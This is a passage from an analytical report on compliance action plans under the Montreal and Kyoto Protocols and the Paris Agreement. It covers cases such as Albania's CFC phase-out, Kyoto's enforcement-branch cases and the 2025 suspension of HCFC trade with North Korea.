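Read literally, the clause would protect Albania only once it met the control measures, when it would no longer need a plan. In practice, the Secretariat measured such countries against their plans, and it described the ceilings in plan decisions as the "primary determinant" of whether a country was keeping to its obligations. Albania did not have to submit a plan to be treated as in good standing. The 2002 decision, which only asked it for a plan, contains the same clause. A country in breach therefore keeps its good standing by default,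 and the parties would have to decide to withdraw it.

The parties then cautioned Albania that if it failed to return to compliance "in a timely manner", they would consider measures under item C of the indicative list, such as ensuring that other countries stopped supplying it with CFCs. Because Albania imported all the CFCs it used, this would have meant an immediate and complete phase-out, which is far harsher than the limit it had broken. The threat was otherwise vague, because the parties did not define "a timely manner" and committed only to considering measures.

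The parties used the same text for other countries but changed the amounts. In UNEP's *Decision XV/36*, from the same meeting, Libya committed to going from 985 ODP-tonnes in 2001 to 710 in 2003, 610 in 2004 and 303 in 2005. UNEP's *Decision XXVI/15*, on North Korea, repeated most of the wording eleven years later.

Some of the schedules were more lenient than Albania's. Under a draft of July 2004, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines would cut its CFC consumption by a fifth or a quarter each year, from 3.07 ODP-tonnes in 2003 to 0.62 in 2009, and return to compliance by 2010. The limit fell to zero in 2010, so the plan would have let the country exceed its limit every year until then. Two decades later the parties were less lenient and rejected the same country's proposal for an HFC plan running until 2035.

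### Albania's results

Albania's CFC consumption fell to 49.9 ODP-tonnes in 2002 and 35.0 in 2003, then rose slightly to 36.6 in 2004. In both 2003 and 2004 it was below the plan's ceilings, which were 68.0 and 61.2, and below the treaty's own limit of 40.8. Albania was therefore back in compliance in 2003, the year the parties accepted a ceiling almost twice its actual use.

The parties may not have known this. In mid-2004 Albania still had not sent all its data for 1999 to 2002, and the plan starts from 2001, when consumption was at its peak. The first two benchmarks did not require Albania to do anything, much like Russia's ceiling for 1996.

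The demanding part of the plan began in 2005, when the treaty limit halved. Albania needed only a slight cut from its 2004 level that year, but it had to cut by more than half to reach the 15.2 ODP-tonnes allowed for 2006. The evidence that it kept to the ceilings from 2005 to 2007 is indirect. A UNEP document shows that the Committee still had the plan on its agenda in September 2007, and the parties took no further decision on Albania after 2003, though they did take one on Bosnia and Herzegovina when it exceeded its CFC limits in 2007 and 2008. The evidence for 2008 is direct, because Albania reported zero against a ceiling of 2.2 ODP-tonnes, a year before the plan required it to stop.

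Albania missed the 2004 deadline for its licensing system and equipment ban. It then reported that it expected to have the licensing system by June 2005 and the ban by January 2006. On 7 July 2005, its Council of Ministers published a decision that introduced both. The Committee noted this "with appreciation" at its December meeting, and the delay had no consequences.

Albania's consumption fell by almost half between 2001 and 2004, before the country had a licensing system, so import permits cannot explain that fall. The early figures are less reliable than the later ones because the government had no permits to count, and part of the drop may reflect poor records rather than a real decline. Importers may also have bought more than they needed in 2000 and 2001 and then sold from stock, which would lower the later figures because consumption is counted when a tonne enters the country. The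 totals fit all of these explanations. Licences and quotas could have contributed to the last and steepest cuts, which came after July 2005.

### Substitutes, money and border control

The steps were achievable largely because industrialised countries had already had to give up CFCs. By 2000, manufacturers were selling refrigerators, car air conditioners and spray cans that did not need these chemicals, and a country like Albania could use those products instead of developing its own. It had to stop importing old equipment that used CFCs, keep the equipment it had running on less refrigerant, and wait for it to wear out.

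Countries found limits harder to meet when they had no good replacement for a substance. In Bangladesh, manufacturers still used CFCs in inhalers for asthma patients, and in 2008 the country consumed 158.3 ODP-tonnes of CFCs, 71.1 more than its limit. The parties had agreed in advance to give such cases special consideration. That year Bangladesh kept within its separate plan for methyl chloroform, a solvent. Viet Nam had a similar problem with halons. It reported a return to compliance for 2003 before it had agreed to any plan, but warned that it might break the limit again from time to time to refill the fire-fighting systems on its oil platforms. The Committee suggested that it import only recycled halons.

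The Multilateral Fund paid for much of the remaining work. By the time of the 2002 decision it had approved $215,060 for Albania, but had not yet approved the country's national programme. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the total had reached $4,136,653 by the end of 2025, though this also covers later gases. In countries without chemical factories, the money went mainly into refrigerant management plans, which trained technicians to recover and reuse refrigerant instead of releasing it, and customs officers to recognise it. Countries that used less than 2 ODP-tonnes of certain solvents could apply for $20,000 to $40,000 for technical advice or help with drafting laws. The Fund's staff also tracked retail prices, on the theory that a country is more likely to comply as refrigerant becomes more expensive. From about 2003 the Fund also financed a network of officials in Europe and Central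 Asia. According to a UNEP booklet, countries could help one another directly through this network.

The money's effect is hard to judge because almost every country in breach received some. In July 2005 the Fund's secretariat said that every country in breach of its CFC limits would have had assistance once a project for Saint Vincent was approved. Armenia is a rare exception. It could not draw on the Fund until it ratified the London Amendment, but it still kept its CFC consumption within the freeze, and the parties congratulated it in UNEP's *Decision XV/27*. However, the freeze was the easiest step, and one country's record is weak evidence about the later cuts of 50 and 85 per cent.

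The Fund could also apply pressure by shortening grants. By late 2005 it had renewed its grants for the national offices that run ozone policy in seventeen countries for one year instead of the usual two, because those countries were in breach of either their limits or their reporting duties. Their governments therefore had to account for themselves twice as often. This mild penalty is hard to reconcile with the promise to treat them like parties in good standing, but a small ministry probably noticed it more than a distant threat of trade measures.

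Border control mattered because a government cannot limit what it does not know about. Armenia discovered in 2004 that it had consumed 1.02 ODP-tonnes of methyl bromide, although its baseline was zero and it had expected none. It had no legal power to control imports of the chemical at the time, and a consultant came across it while collecting data on flour and wheat production. Officials in Nepal, by contrast, seized a shipment of CFCs and reported it. Under the parties' rules, smuggled goods do not count towards a country's consumption as long as it keeps them off its own market, so a customs service can report what it finds without harming its country's record. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties praised Nepal for the seizure but told it that selling any of the CFCs at home would put it in breach and oblige it to submit a plan.

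### Changing the baseline or the plan

A country can also leave the list of suspected breaches by showing that its baseline was wrong. In 2001 the parties decided that requests to change a baseline should go to the Committee, which checks them with the Secretariat and the Fund's Executive Committee before the Meeting of the Parties votes. Decision XV/19, adopted in 2003, sets out the evidence a country must provide. When Lebanon, the Philippines and Thailand requested new methyl bromide baselines in 2004, the Committee asked for their full survey reports and an account of how they had collected and verified the new figures.

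The parties have good reason to be strict about requests to change baselines. If a country with a baseline of 100 must cut to 50 per cent and uses 70, it is 20 over its limit. If the other parties accept that the baseline should have been 150, the limit becomes 75 and the country complies without cutting its use. Governments have a strong motive to search old records for errors when they are over a limit and little motive when an error works in their favour, so requests are likely to lean towards higher baselines even if each one is honest. Belize's request for a lower baseline is an exception. The evidence rules are the main protection against this bias.

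The Committee's decisions on requests for new baselines varied enough to suggest that it read the evidence. In 2007 the parties recorded a possible breach by Saudi Arabia over methyl bromide and asked for a plan. The following year the Committee accepted Saudi Arabia's case for a new baseline of 204.1 ODP-tonnes, according to UNEP's *Status of information provided by Parties in accordance with Article 7* (2008). Ukraine also requested a new methyl bromide baseline, but dropped the request after being told to supply more information. In 2025 the Committee backed new baselines for Brazil, Guinea and Morocco, among others, but asked Armenia and Somalia for better evidence.

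A country over its limit could sometimes choose between seeking a new baseline and drawing up a plan. The Federated States of Micronesia reported CFC consumption above the freeze and said that its baseline, an estimate, was incorrect. UNEP advised it either to apply for a revision or to draw up a new plan. A revision means that the country exceeded its limit by less than it had appeared to, or not at all, while a country that draws up a plan accepts that it must reduce its consumption.

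Sometimes the parties replaced a plan with an easier or longer one. They adopted revised methyl bromide plans for Honduras and Uruguay in 2005 and for Guatemala in 2006. The Fund was paying for phase-out work on its own schedules, so a change in the treaty's benchmarks could also disrupt its funding arrangements. In 2005 its Executive Committee deferred requests from Honduras and Uruguay to revise those schedules.

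A replacement plan can also let a country meet its benchmark without cutting consumption, because the Secretariat compares each year's consumption with the ceiling in force. If a country uses 120 against a ceiling of 100, and the parties then raise the next year's ceiling from 80 to 130, it can use 120 again and the next report will show it within its benchmark.

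## Kyoto's compliance action plans, 2001 to the present

Kyoto's negotiators wrote the requirements for compliance action plans into the rules before any country had broken a limit, whereas the Montreal parties had worked out their standard plan case by case. The negotiators settled the text at Marrakesh in 2001, and the parties to the Kyoto Protocol, an agreement under the United Nations climate convention (UNFCCC), adopted it in December 2005 as decision 27/CMP.1. A country in breach could therefore know in advance when its plan was due, what it had to contain and which rights it would lose in the meantime.

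The Compliance Committee has an enforcement branch made up of legal experts and a facilitative branch that advises countries and can warn them early. Members of both branches serve as individuals and take an oath of impartiality, unlike the government representatives on Montreal's Implementation Committee. Most cases begin with an expert review team, made up of specialists from several countries, who check an industrialised country's emission reports and refer the problems they cannot resolve to the committee.

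The enforcement branch's findings take effect without a vote of all the parties. A country can appeal to the parties only if the branch finds that it missed its emission target, and only on the ground that the procedure was unfair. The appeal needs three-quarters of the votes to succeed. According to Climate Action Network (2021), an alliance of environmental groups, even this narrow right of appeal was a significant concession to developing countries, which did not want the branch to be wholly independent of the parties.

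### Separate rules for reports, trading and targets

Each industrialised country had to run a national system (the offices, staff and methods it used to estimate its emissions) and keep a registry, the electronic account book for its allowances. A country that failed in either duty had three months to send the enforcement branch a plan that analysed the causes and set out the measures it would take, with a timetable of at most twelve months. It then had to report regularly on its progress. The branch could take the cause and seriousness of the failure into account.

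To trade in the carbon market, a country had to meet separate conditions, including having a working national system and registry. The branch suspended any country that did not meet them until it had resolved the problem. The suspension covered trade in national allowances and in credits from emission-cutting projects abroad. A serious reporting failure usually led to both an action plan and a suspension.

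When a country missed its emission target, the enforcement branch had to declare the breach, deduct 1.3 times the excess from the country's next emission budget, demand a compliance action plan and stop the country from selling allowances. The plan had to explain how the country would meet its next target, giving priority to domestic measures. Its timetable could run for up to three years, or to the end of the next period if that came sooner, and had to allow a check on progress every year. These yearly checks would have been Kyoto's nearest equivalent to Montreal's benchmarks.

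### What 100 tonnes too many would cost

A country that exceeded its emissions budget by 100 tonnes would lose 130 tonnes from its next budget. The rules gave every country 100 days after the final expert reviews to avoid this penalty by buying enough emission units to cover any excess.

If a country with a budget of 460 million tonnes for 2008 to 2012 emits 490 million and buys 10 million allowances during the 100 days, it remains 20 million short. The branch then deducts 26 million tonnes from its next budget, reducing a budget of 440 million to 414 million. The country can still buy allowances, but it may not sell them until the branch accepts that it will meet its next target or it has met that target.

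The extra 30 per cent works like interest on a loan, at about 5.4 per cent a year over five years. A government that expected allowance prices to fall by more than 23 per cent would save money by missing its target and buying later. The rule is still stricter than Montreal's practice, which does not require a country to make up its excess.

Countries could offset the deduction when they negotiated their future emissions budgets. A country that expected to lose 26 million tonnes could hold out for a budget of 466 million and still end up with 440 million. The deduction's legal force was also uncertain. Under Article 18 of the Protocol, the parties could attach binding consequences to a breach only by amending the treaty, but they had adopted these rules by an ordinary decision, so a country could have argued that the deduction did not bind it.

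### The cases

The UNFCCC secretariat's website lists twelve enforcement-branch cases. The table and the counts below cover eight of them, leaving out those on Bulgaria, Monaco, Kazakhstan and Liechtenstein. Most of the dates come from the 2008 and 2012 editions of UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties*. The dates for Ukraine's second case come from the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Ukraine under the Kyoto Protocol II*.

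| Country | Fault | Breach found | Plan | Resolved | Months from finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | National system | 17 April 2008 | 16 July 2008, insufficient; revised 27 October | 13 November 2008 | 6.9 |
| Canada | No registry at the time of the review | No finding | None | Dropped 15 June 2008 | – |
| Croatia | Calculation of its emission budget | 26 November 2009 | Rejected 18 November 2011; revised 27 December | 8 February 2012 | 26.4 |
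| Romania | National system | 27 August 2011 | 3 November 2011, accepted 15 November | 13 July 2012 | 10.5 |
| Ukraine | National system | 12 October 2011 | 8 December 2011, accepted 21 December | 9 March 2012 | 4.9 |
| Lithuania | National system | 21 December 2011 | 27 March 2012, accepted 2 May | 24 October 2012 | 10.1 |
| Slovakia | National system, incomplete estimates | 17 August 2012 | 21 September 2012, accepted 23 October | Still open in late October 2012 | – |
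| Ukraine | Late final report, too few allowances retired | 7 September 2016 | December 2016 | 6 September 2017 | 12.0 |

Six of the seven countries' plans led to a resolved case, with a median of about ten months, and only Croatia took more than a year. By comparison, the Montreal parties took almost two and a half years to accept a plan for Albania. But the two sets of plans had very different purposes. None of the Kyoto plans in the table required a government to reduce its emissions. They repaired inventories and accounts, which a ministry can do in months by hiring staff and writing down who is responsible for what. Replacing power stations or insulating houses takes much longer, so the speed of these cases is weak evidence of how a plan for a missed target would have fared.

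### Greece's inventory office

Greece was the first country the enforcement branch found in breach. In the first half of 2007 its environment ministry took over the technical work on the inventory from a contractor, and by early 2008 it had handed part of it to another contractor. The expert reviewers examined the system during the first handover. They could not tell who was responsible for what or how the old team had passed on its knowledge, and they had no chance to meet the new staff. Greece's inventory for 2005, due on 15 April 2007, arrived on 23 November.

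The case reached the Compliance Committee on 31 December 2007. The branch heard Greece in early March, with advice from four experts, two of whom had been on the review team. It acknowledged the progress Greece reported with its new arrangements but doubted that the system would survive the next change of staff or contractor, and it made a preliminary finding of breach. Greece then submitted its next inventory on time, but the branch replied that one on-time inventory did not prove that the system worked. It confirmed the finding on 17 April by eight votes to one.

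The decision suspended Greece from the carbon market and gave it three months to submit a plan. The plan had to explain how Greece would keep its system running through transitions and arrange for reviewers to visit. Greece sent its plan one day before the deadline. Twelve weeks later the branch found that the plan contained too little information to assess and asked for a revised version.

At the same meeting, the branch proposed a rule to prevent a repeat. A plan would have to address each required element in a separate section and answer any specific points in the decision. The branch would try to review each plan within four weeks, a third of the time its latest review had taken.

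Greece sent its revised plan on 27 October, according to the UNFCCC. The Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Greece Under The Kyoto Protocol* records that the branch restored Greece's trading rights on 13 November. The revised plan can hardly have made much difference in those seventeen days. The branch had said in March that only another visit by reviewers and a check of an inventory from the new system could settle whether Greece complied, and the secretariat had forwarded the report of that review a week before the revised plan arrived. The plan mainly helped by committing Greece to an outside inspection.

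### Ukraine's suspension from the market

Ukraine's first case was faster. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the country's system for estimating emissions could not classify land consistently or account for all changes in the carbon stored in forests and soils. Reviewers examining its 2010 inventory reported the problem in June 2011, more than a year after Ukraine submitted the figures. The branch held a hearing in August and confirmed the breach on 12 October. UNFCCC's *Informal information note by the secretariat* explained that the question did not directly bear on whether Ukraine would meet its emission target.

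The suspension stopped Ukraine from selling almost all types of allowance and credit, except some from projects that had passed a special verification. This mattered because Ukraine had a large surplus to sell, as its economy had collapsed after the base year of 1990 and its emissions were far below its limit. Carbon Market Watch (2013), a campaign group, put the surplus at 2.6 billion tonnes, second only to Russia's 5.8 billion. Romania, suspended six weeks before Ukraine, had a surplus of about 0.7 billion tonnes.

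Ukraine submitted its plan in early December. The branch approved it on 21 December, after collecting votes electronically because too few members had attended the meeting. Thirty-three days later, Ukraine asked for its trading rights back, citing a newer review that had raised no question about its inventory. The branch put off its decision in February because Ukraine had not yet carried out all the measures in the plan and the newer review had left some uncertainties. After taking expert advice, it restored Ukraine's trading rights on 9 March 2012.

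The quick request suggests that Ukraine cared about the suspension, though it doesn't prove that the suspension caused the repairs. Reviewers would have pressed Ukraine about its inventory anyway, and the newer review covered figures that Ukraine had submitted before the suspension.

### Plans that the branch sent back

The branch also refused to restore trading rights when a country had an accepted plan but had not shown results. Lithuania received approval for its plan in May 2012 and asked for reinstatement in June, but the branch refused in July because the problem still existed. Reviewers visited Lithuania for two days in late September, and the branch restored the country's rights on 24 October, within two weeks of their report. An accepted plan therefore did not give a country the protection that Montreal's good-standing clause did.

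Croatia's case took more than two years because the country disputed the reviewers' figure for its emission budget and appealed to the assembly of all Kyoto parties. The parties ran out of time to consider the appeal and moved it to the following year's agenda, according to the UNFCCC. In November 2011 the branch rejected Croatia's plan because it did not meet the terms of the original decision. Croatia sent a revised plan six weeks later. Because the dispute was over a number, the plan could do little except record that Croatia now accepted the reviewers' figures. Croatia had its trading rights back by February.

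Canada set up its missing registry before the branch reached a finding. It had no registry when the reviewers examined its first report under the Protocol, and it blamed the delay on government purchasing rules. The secretariat published a favourable technical assessment of the new registry on 12 June 2008, two days before the hearing. The branch dropped the case on 15 June but noted that Canada had been in breach when the review report came out.

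Canada objected even to that remark, arguing that the branch could rule only on present breaches because the rules refer to a party that "is" not in compliance. The parties to the Montreal Protocol also rule on past breaches, as in the draft decision on Israel's past excess.

### The penalty that the branch never seems to have used

Of the cases in the table, Ukraine's second came closest to triggering the penalty for a missed target. At the end of the first period, each country had to retire one allowance for every tonne it had emitted, so that nobody could use that allowance again. Ukraine submitted its final report late, the report did not match the central transaction records, and Ukraine had not retired enough allowances to cover its emissions.

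Ukraine's apparent missed target looks like a bookkeeping fault, because the country had some 2.6 billion tonnes of spare allowances. The branch treated it as one. It found a breach of the reporting rules, for which the consequences were a public declaration and a plan, and did not apply the 1.3 deduction. Ukraine revised its report in July 2017, and the branch closed the case that September, almost five years after the commitment period ended.

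The branch does not appear to have applied the deduction to any other country either. One reason is that a country that had emitted too much could find ample allowances to buy before the 100 days ran out. Carbon Market Watch put the total surplus from the first period at more than 13 billion tonnes and explained that many formerly communist countries had received targets well above what they were already emitting. The economic crisis added to the surplus in western Europe.

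The penalty also required a country to have an emissions budget for the next period, from which the branch could deduct tonnes. Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty but accepted no target for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that set the second period's targets entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended. The parties would have had to set a new deduction rate by amendment for breaches in the second period, and they never agreed on a third period.

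### Canada's withdrawal

Canada was heading for the largest clear-cut miss. Its target was 6 per cent below its base-year emissions, but official projections put it 21 per cent above them for 2008 to 2012. Over five years, this gap of 27 percentage points adds up to 135 per cent of base-year emissions. With the surcharge, Canada would have started the next period owing about 1.75 times its base-year emissions.

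Canada could probably have met its Kyoto target by buying other countries' surplus allowances. In a letter to the Compliance Committee, it gave its 2020 goal as 607 million tonnes, 17 per cent below 2005, which implies emissions of about 731 million tonnes in 2005. Its base-year emissions were lower than that, so its excess for the whole period was at most about a billion tonnes, less than 8 per cent of the estimated surplus in other countries. But Canada told the reviewers that it did not plan to make significant use of the carbon market. That decision seems to reflect a lack of will, which fits poorly with the Chayeses' view that states mostly fall short because they lack capacity.

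Canada instead withdrew from the protocol, effective 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the end of the first commitment period and well before anyone could judge its results. The facilitative branch had meanwhile opened its first early-warning case, and in February 2012 it offered Canada a dialogue and advice on meeting its target. Canada's climate ambassador, Guy Saint-Jacques, answered in April that Canada would no longer be a party "when compliance would be assessed" and that he saw little value in further talks. The branch's chair pointed out that Canada was still bound for the time being. In October the branch published the letters and closed the matter.

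The Kyoto compliance system had no stronger response, since its rules contained no fines and the enforcement branch could not act on a target before the period ended. Russia would have lost its export markets by leaving the Montreal Protocol, but Canada lost only access to a carbon market it had hardly intended to use. The surcharge cannot be the main reason Canada left, since it would have owed the basic 135 per cent without any penalty. But a penalty deducted from future allowances does not deter a government that does not intend to accept another emissions budget.

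The early warning also came too late to help. The reviewers expressed "strong concern" in November 2011, when only fourteen months of the five-year period were left. Under annual limits like Montreal's, Canada would have been in breach after its first year over the limit, and the parties could have asked for a plan while most of the period remained.

### Action plans under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept Kyoto's action plans but dropped its penalties. Each government now sets its own emission target, and the treaty does not legally oblige it to meet that target. Article 15 creates a committee of twelve experts that must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. Under the rules governments adopted at Katowice in 2018, the committee can open a case on its own initiative when a government has not communicated a target or submitted a required report. It cannot judge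 whether a target is ambitious enough, deduct tonnes, or suspend a country from emissions trading.

The Paris Agreement's compliance committee can recommend that a government draw up an action plan, and it can help write one if the government asks. The government is free to ignore the recommendation, and the rules only encourage it to report its progress.

Slovakia's case is the closest Kyoto precedent for this approach. The branch decided that Slovakia's national system had worked poorly in part, so the country was in breach of its reporting duties but kept its right to trade in the carbon market. Slovakia still sent a plan and a progress report within five weeks of the final decision, faster than any suspended country in the table. But it could have lost its trading rights if its system had got worse, and the Paris committee cannot impose a similar measure.

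## New gases and the first trade suspension, 2010 to 2026

Kyoto's enforcement branch suspended Greece from the carbon market the first time it found a country in breach. The Montreal parties had held a similar power since 1992, under item C of their indicative list, but did not use it until November 2025, against North Korea.

By then the Implementation Committee was dealing with newer gases. Developing countries' limits on CFCs had reached zero in 2010. Their first limit on HCFCs, the stopgap refrigerants, took effect in 2013, and for most of them the first limit on HFCs followed in 2024. Both limits froze consumption at the baseline, as the first CFC limit had in 1999.

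### North Korea's two plans

North Korea both makes and imports HCFCs, so the treaty limits its production and consumption separately. In 2013 it exceeded both limits by about 15 per cent, consuming 90.6 ODP-tonnes against a limit of 78.0 and producing 31.8 against 27.6. The parties accepted a plan the next year. It allowed North Korea to consume 80.0 ODP-tonnes in 2014 and 70.16, the treaty limit, in each of the next three years. Production could be 29.0 ODP-tonnes in 2014 and 27.6 in 2015 before it had to meet the treaty limit of 24.84. In total, the plan allowed only 2 ODP-tonnes of consumption and about 4 of production above the treaty limits. By then the Multilateral Fund had approved $22.9 million for the country.

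The parties next found North Korea in breach for 2019, when it consumed 72.27 ODP-tonnes against a limit of 70.2 and produced 26.95 against a limit of 24.8. They mentioned no breach in the years between in their decision, so the country probably kept to the first plan.

An excess of 3 per cent would have been easy to correct under the old limit, but in January 2020 the limit fell from 90 to 65 per cent of the baseline, so the same consumption was now 43 per cent over. The second plan, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6*, accepted the 2019 levels for 2020 as well and set ceilings for the following three years. The table gives the amounts in ODP-tonnes.

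| Year | Consumption: treaty limit | Plan ceiling | Reported | Production: treaty limit | Plan ceiling | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50.7 | 58.00 | 58.03 | 17.9 | 24.80 | 24.81 |
| 2022 | 50.7 | 58.00 | Within ceiling | 17.9 | 24.80 | Within ceiling |
| 2023 | 50.7 | 33.20 | 57.76 | 17.9 | 0 | 24.77 |
| 2024 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 51.43 | 17.9 | 17.9 | 21.61 |

The production schedule was strict overall. A year without production would have put North Korea about 18 ODP-tonnes below the treaty limit, more than the roughly 14 by which the plan let it exceed that limit in 2021 and 2022 combined. But almost all of the required cuts fell in the final year. The ceiling for 2021 and 2022 was about the same as the limit that North Korea had narrowly exceeded in 2019, and then production had to stop. The other parties could not tell from the early benchmarks whether the government was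 preparing to close its plant.

North Korea kept within its plan in 2020 but slightly exceeded the 2021 ceilings. If the gas was HCFC-22, the excess was about 180 kilograms of production and 550 kilograms of consumption. The parties still treated it as a breach, because the country's output was far above the treaty limit and only the plan excused that. According to the Ozone Secretariat, two North Korean representatives told it in March 2024 that the excess was a calculation error. Their government could have sent a corrected figure with an explanatory note, but never did.

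In 2023, when production should have ended, the plant reportedly made almost the same amount as in 2021. Such steady figures, so close to the 2021 ceiling, could mean that the government controlled output very precisely, or that officials calculated the reported figures from the ceiling. Nobody outside the country has checked. The Committee would need an invitation to do so, and the Secretariat's representative knew of no case in which the Committee had gathered information inside a country.

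### Four cautions

The parties ended their 2014 and 2020 decisions on North Korea with the standard caution about item C. They repeated it in 2023, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/18*, after the Committee had asked three times about the 2021 figures and received no answer. North Korea's data for 2022 were also overdue by then. The parties gave it until 15 March 2024 to explain itself and, if appropriate, send a revised plan.

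North Korea submitted its 2022 data, which showed that it had kept to its ceilings that year. It did not submit the explanation or the revised plan, and its 2023 data were now late. In late 2024 the parties issued a fourth caution, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/16*, set a new deadline of 31 March 2025 and invited the government to send a representative to the Committee.

A North Korean representative read a statement saying that his country had partially banned HCFC imports and run awareness campaigns, but had not received the technology or money it considered the basic condition for carrying out its plan. The Committee told him that it would recommend measures under item C if North Korea did not respond as requested. It had heard nothing more when it met again on 31 October 2025, and several members said that the country had been given enough requests and cautions.

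A few days later, in Nairobi, the parties adopted all nine decisions the Committee had proposed, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported. One of them, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12*, prohibits trade in HCFCs between North Korea and every other party. The parties wrote that they were suspending trade "in order to assist" the country in returning to compliance. The suspension lasts until North Korea's reported data show that it complies and the Committee recommends lifting it, or until the parties decide otherwise.

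Five years had passed since the parties accepted the second plan, and four since the first missed benchmark. Most of that time was spent waiting for letters between yearly Meetings.

### What the suspension can stop

North Korea's own consumption and production figures imply net imports of about 33 ODP-tonnes in 2023 and 30 in 2024, equivalent to between 500 and 600 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year. Yet no party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea after 2021, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and exporters had named the destination for 99 per cent of the controlled substances they reported shipping in 2024. The discrepancy could mean that some exporters failed to report their sales, that smugglers supplied the gas, or that North Korea's figures are wrong.

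The suspension stopped little trade that the parties knew about. A few of them had reported small imports from North Korea in 2025. If any party reports HCFC trade with the country now, the Secretariat will tell the Committee, but a supplier who had been hiding sales has little reason to start declaring them.

Even a fully effective import ban would not bring North Korea's production within its limit. In 2025 the limits fell again, to 32.5 per cent of the baseline, or about 25 ODP-tonnes of consumption and 9 of production. Without imports, and with the plant running as in 2024, North Korea would consume at most 21.6 ODP-tonnes but still produce more than twice what the treaty allows. Trade measures by other parties can affect a domestic factory only if it depends on foreign materials. Albania was far more vulnerable to the same clause because it imported all its CFCs.

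To have the suspension lifted under the normal procedure, North Korea must now cut its production by nearly 60 per cent and halve its consumption from 2024 levels.

### The aid that did not arrive

In December 2025 North Korea called the suspension wholly unacceptable. It argued in a note that the cuts in its plan had always depended on renewed deliveries of equipment and technology, which had not come. In July 2026 a member of its mission in Thailand told the Secretariat that the country could not return to compliance because of United Nations sanctions.

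The argument has some basis. North Korea stated the condition when it submitted the plan in October 2020, and the Committee's president repeated it to the Meeting of the Parties that year. The Montreal Protocol recognises that developing countries' ability to comply depends on financial help and technology transfer. UNEP and the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which had run the ozone projects in North Korea, confirmed that sanctions had ended their work there.

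The parties nevertheless wrote the ceilings into the 2020 decision as plain commitments. In 2014 they had written that North Korea "should continue to receive international assistance", but in 2020 they wrote that it should "continue to be eligible to receive appropriate assistance", subject to the Security Council's resolutions. The Multilateral Fund's total for the country had grown by only about $660,000 between the two decisions. By 2020 it was fairly predictable that most of the aid would not come, in which case North Korea would miss its benchmarks and nobody else would be in breach.

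The sanctions do not fully explain North Korea's failures. The country needed no foreign equipment to correct its 2021 figures or answer the Committee's letters. UNEP could still offer information and a place at network meetings, but the government had not asked for either. It had, however, skipped meetings outside Bangkok because UNEP could not help with travel. The government's plan had not explicitly mentioned the sanctions. Reported consumption fell by 11 per cent in 2024 without aid, so some reduction was evidently possible.

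The parties could have divided the risk differently by tying each ceiling to the delivery of a named project, so that a year's delay would move the ceiling by a year. Russia's funders had set the opposite condition, tying payments to its reports and closures. Tying ceilings to projects, however, would let a government keep a looser ceiling by obstructing the project. North Korea, which went years without replying to letters, would have been a poor candidate for such an arrangement.

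The Committee's response in July 2026 was mostly about communication. It strongly urged North Korea to set up a stable channel to the Secretariat. If North Korea did not reply adequately within 60 days, the Secretariat was to look for other routes, including a third-party go-between, which the Committee had apparently never tried. The Secretariat was also to summarise the sanctions and what they would mean for a new plan, and to find out whether an online workshop with North Korean officials was feasible. Members had no precedent to follow, and the Secretariat reminded them that lifting sanctions was outside its mandate.

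The Secretariat said that a new plan could take the sanctions into account. But a plan alone would not restore trade, because the parties require data showing compliance. Kyoto's enforcement branch likewise refused to reinstate Lithuania on the basis of an accepted plan.

### Larger excesses in the same year

At least one country exceeded its 2024 limit by a larger proportion than North Korea did. The table shows the data the Committee had for that year, with each country's reported consumption as a multiple of its treaty limit.

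| Country | Gas | Times the limit | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | HFCs | 4.4 | Evidence for a higher baseline judged insufficient |
| Cabo Verde | HFCs | 2.8 | No reply to two letters |
| Israel | HCFCs | 2.7 | Plan submitted, benchmark already met |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | HFCs | 1.8 | Revised plan submitted |
| Zambia | HFCs | 1.2 | Excess removed by corrected data |
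| Tajikistan | HFCs | 1.1 | Plan overdue |
| North Korea | HCFCs | 1.01 (production 1.2) | Trade suspended |

The only country that the parties penalised had the smallest excess consumption, so the size of the excess is very unlikely to have decided the matter. North Korea had broken a plan, by a wide margin in 2023, but the Committee's 2025 warning concerned its failure to respond. The other governments in the table were in their first or second year of correspondence. Most had explained themselves or promised to, and Cabo Verde had been silent only since April.

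Zambia's case shows why the parties give countries time to check their records. Zambia first reported 1,166,837 CO2-equivalent tonnes for 2024, against a limit of 699,513, and blamed a typing error. On 31 October 2025 it sent new data, which were still over the limit, and the following week the parties found it in breach on a figure of 857,857 tonnes. In March 2026 Zambia sent a third version, checked against tax and import records, which removed double-counted refrigerant blends and was within the limit. The Committee, which had been about to supervise an unnecessary reduction, closed the case.

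The Committee's July 2026 report lists sixteen parties with suspected excesses for 2024. Six of them, including Zambia, had corrected their data. Morocco and Bosnia and Herzegovina had shown that they complied with a revised baseline. Only Israel and Saint Vincent had submitted action plans.

Mali wants to raise its baseline by 273.5 per cent. Even that would lift its limit only to about 1.49 million CO2-equivalent tonnes, below the 1.77 million it reported for 2024, so on those figures it would still need a plan. Its evidence was a survey and signed declarations from importers. Officials said the conflict in the country had made invoices and customs papers unavailable. Several members wanted to give Mali more time, and the Committee asked for better documents by 15 September.

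Tajikistan exceeded its HFC limit by 8 per cent in both 2023 and 2024. It attributed the first excess to changes in its environmental law and said it was fully ready to draw up a plan. The parties asked for one by 31 March 2026. Tajikistan had not submitted one by July, and the Committee asked again. Without a plan, Tajikistan had no benchmarks to miss, and the only deadline it had missed was the one for submitting the plan. A government that wanted to delay could exploit this weakness in the remedy, although nothing indicates that Tajikistan is delaying deliberately.

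The outcome of Israel's case depended partly on when it reported its data. Saint Vincent sent its 2024 data in February 2025, which gave the Secretariat time to write to the government, wait for a reply and bring the case to the November meeting, where the parties found a breach. Israel reported on 30 September, the last permitted day, and admitted its excess in the same letter. A month later the Committee could do little more than note this and request a plan. Any finding had to wait until November 2026, by which time Israel's consumption had long been back under the limit. A government that reports on the last day can therefore delay a finding by a year, even unintentionally.

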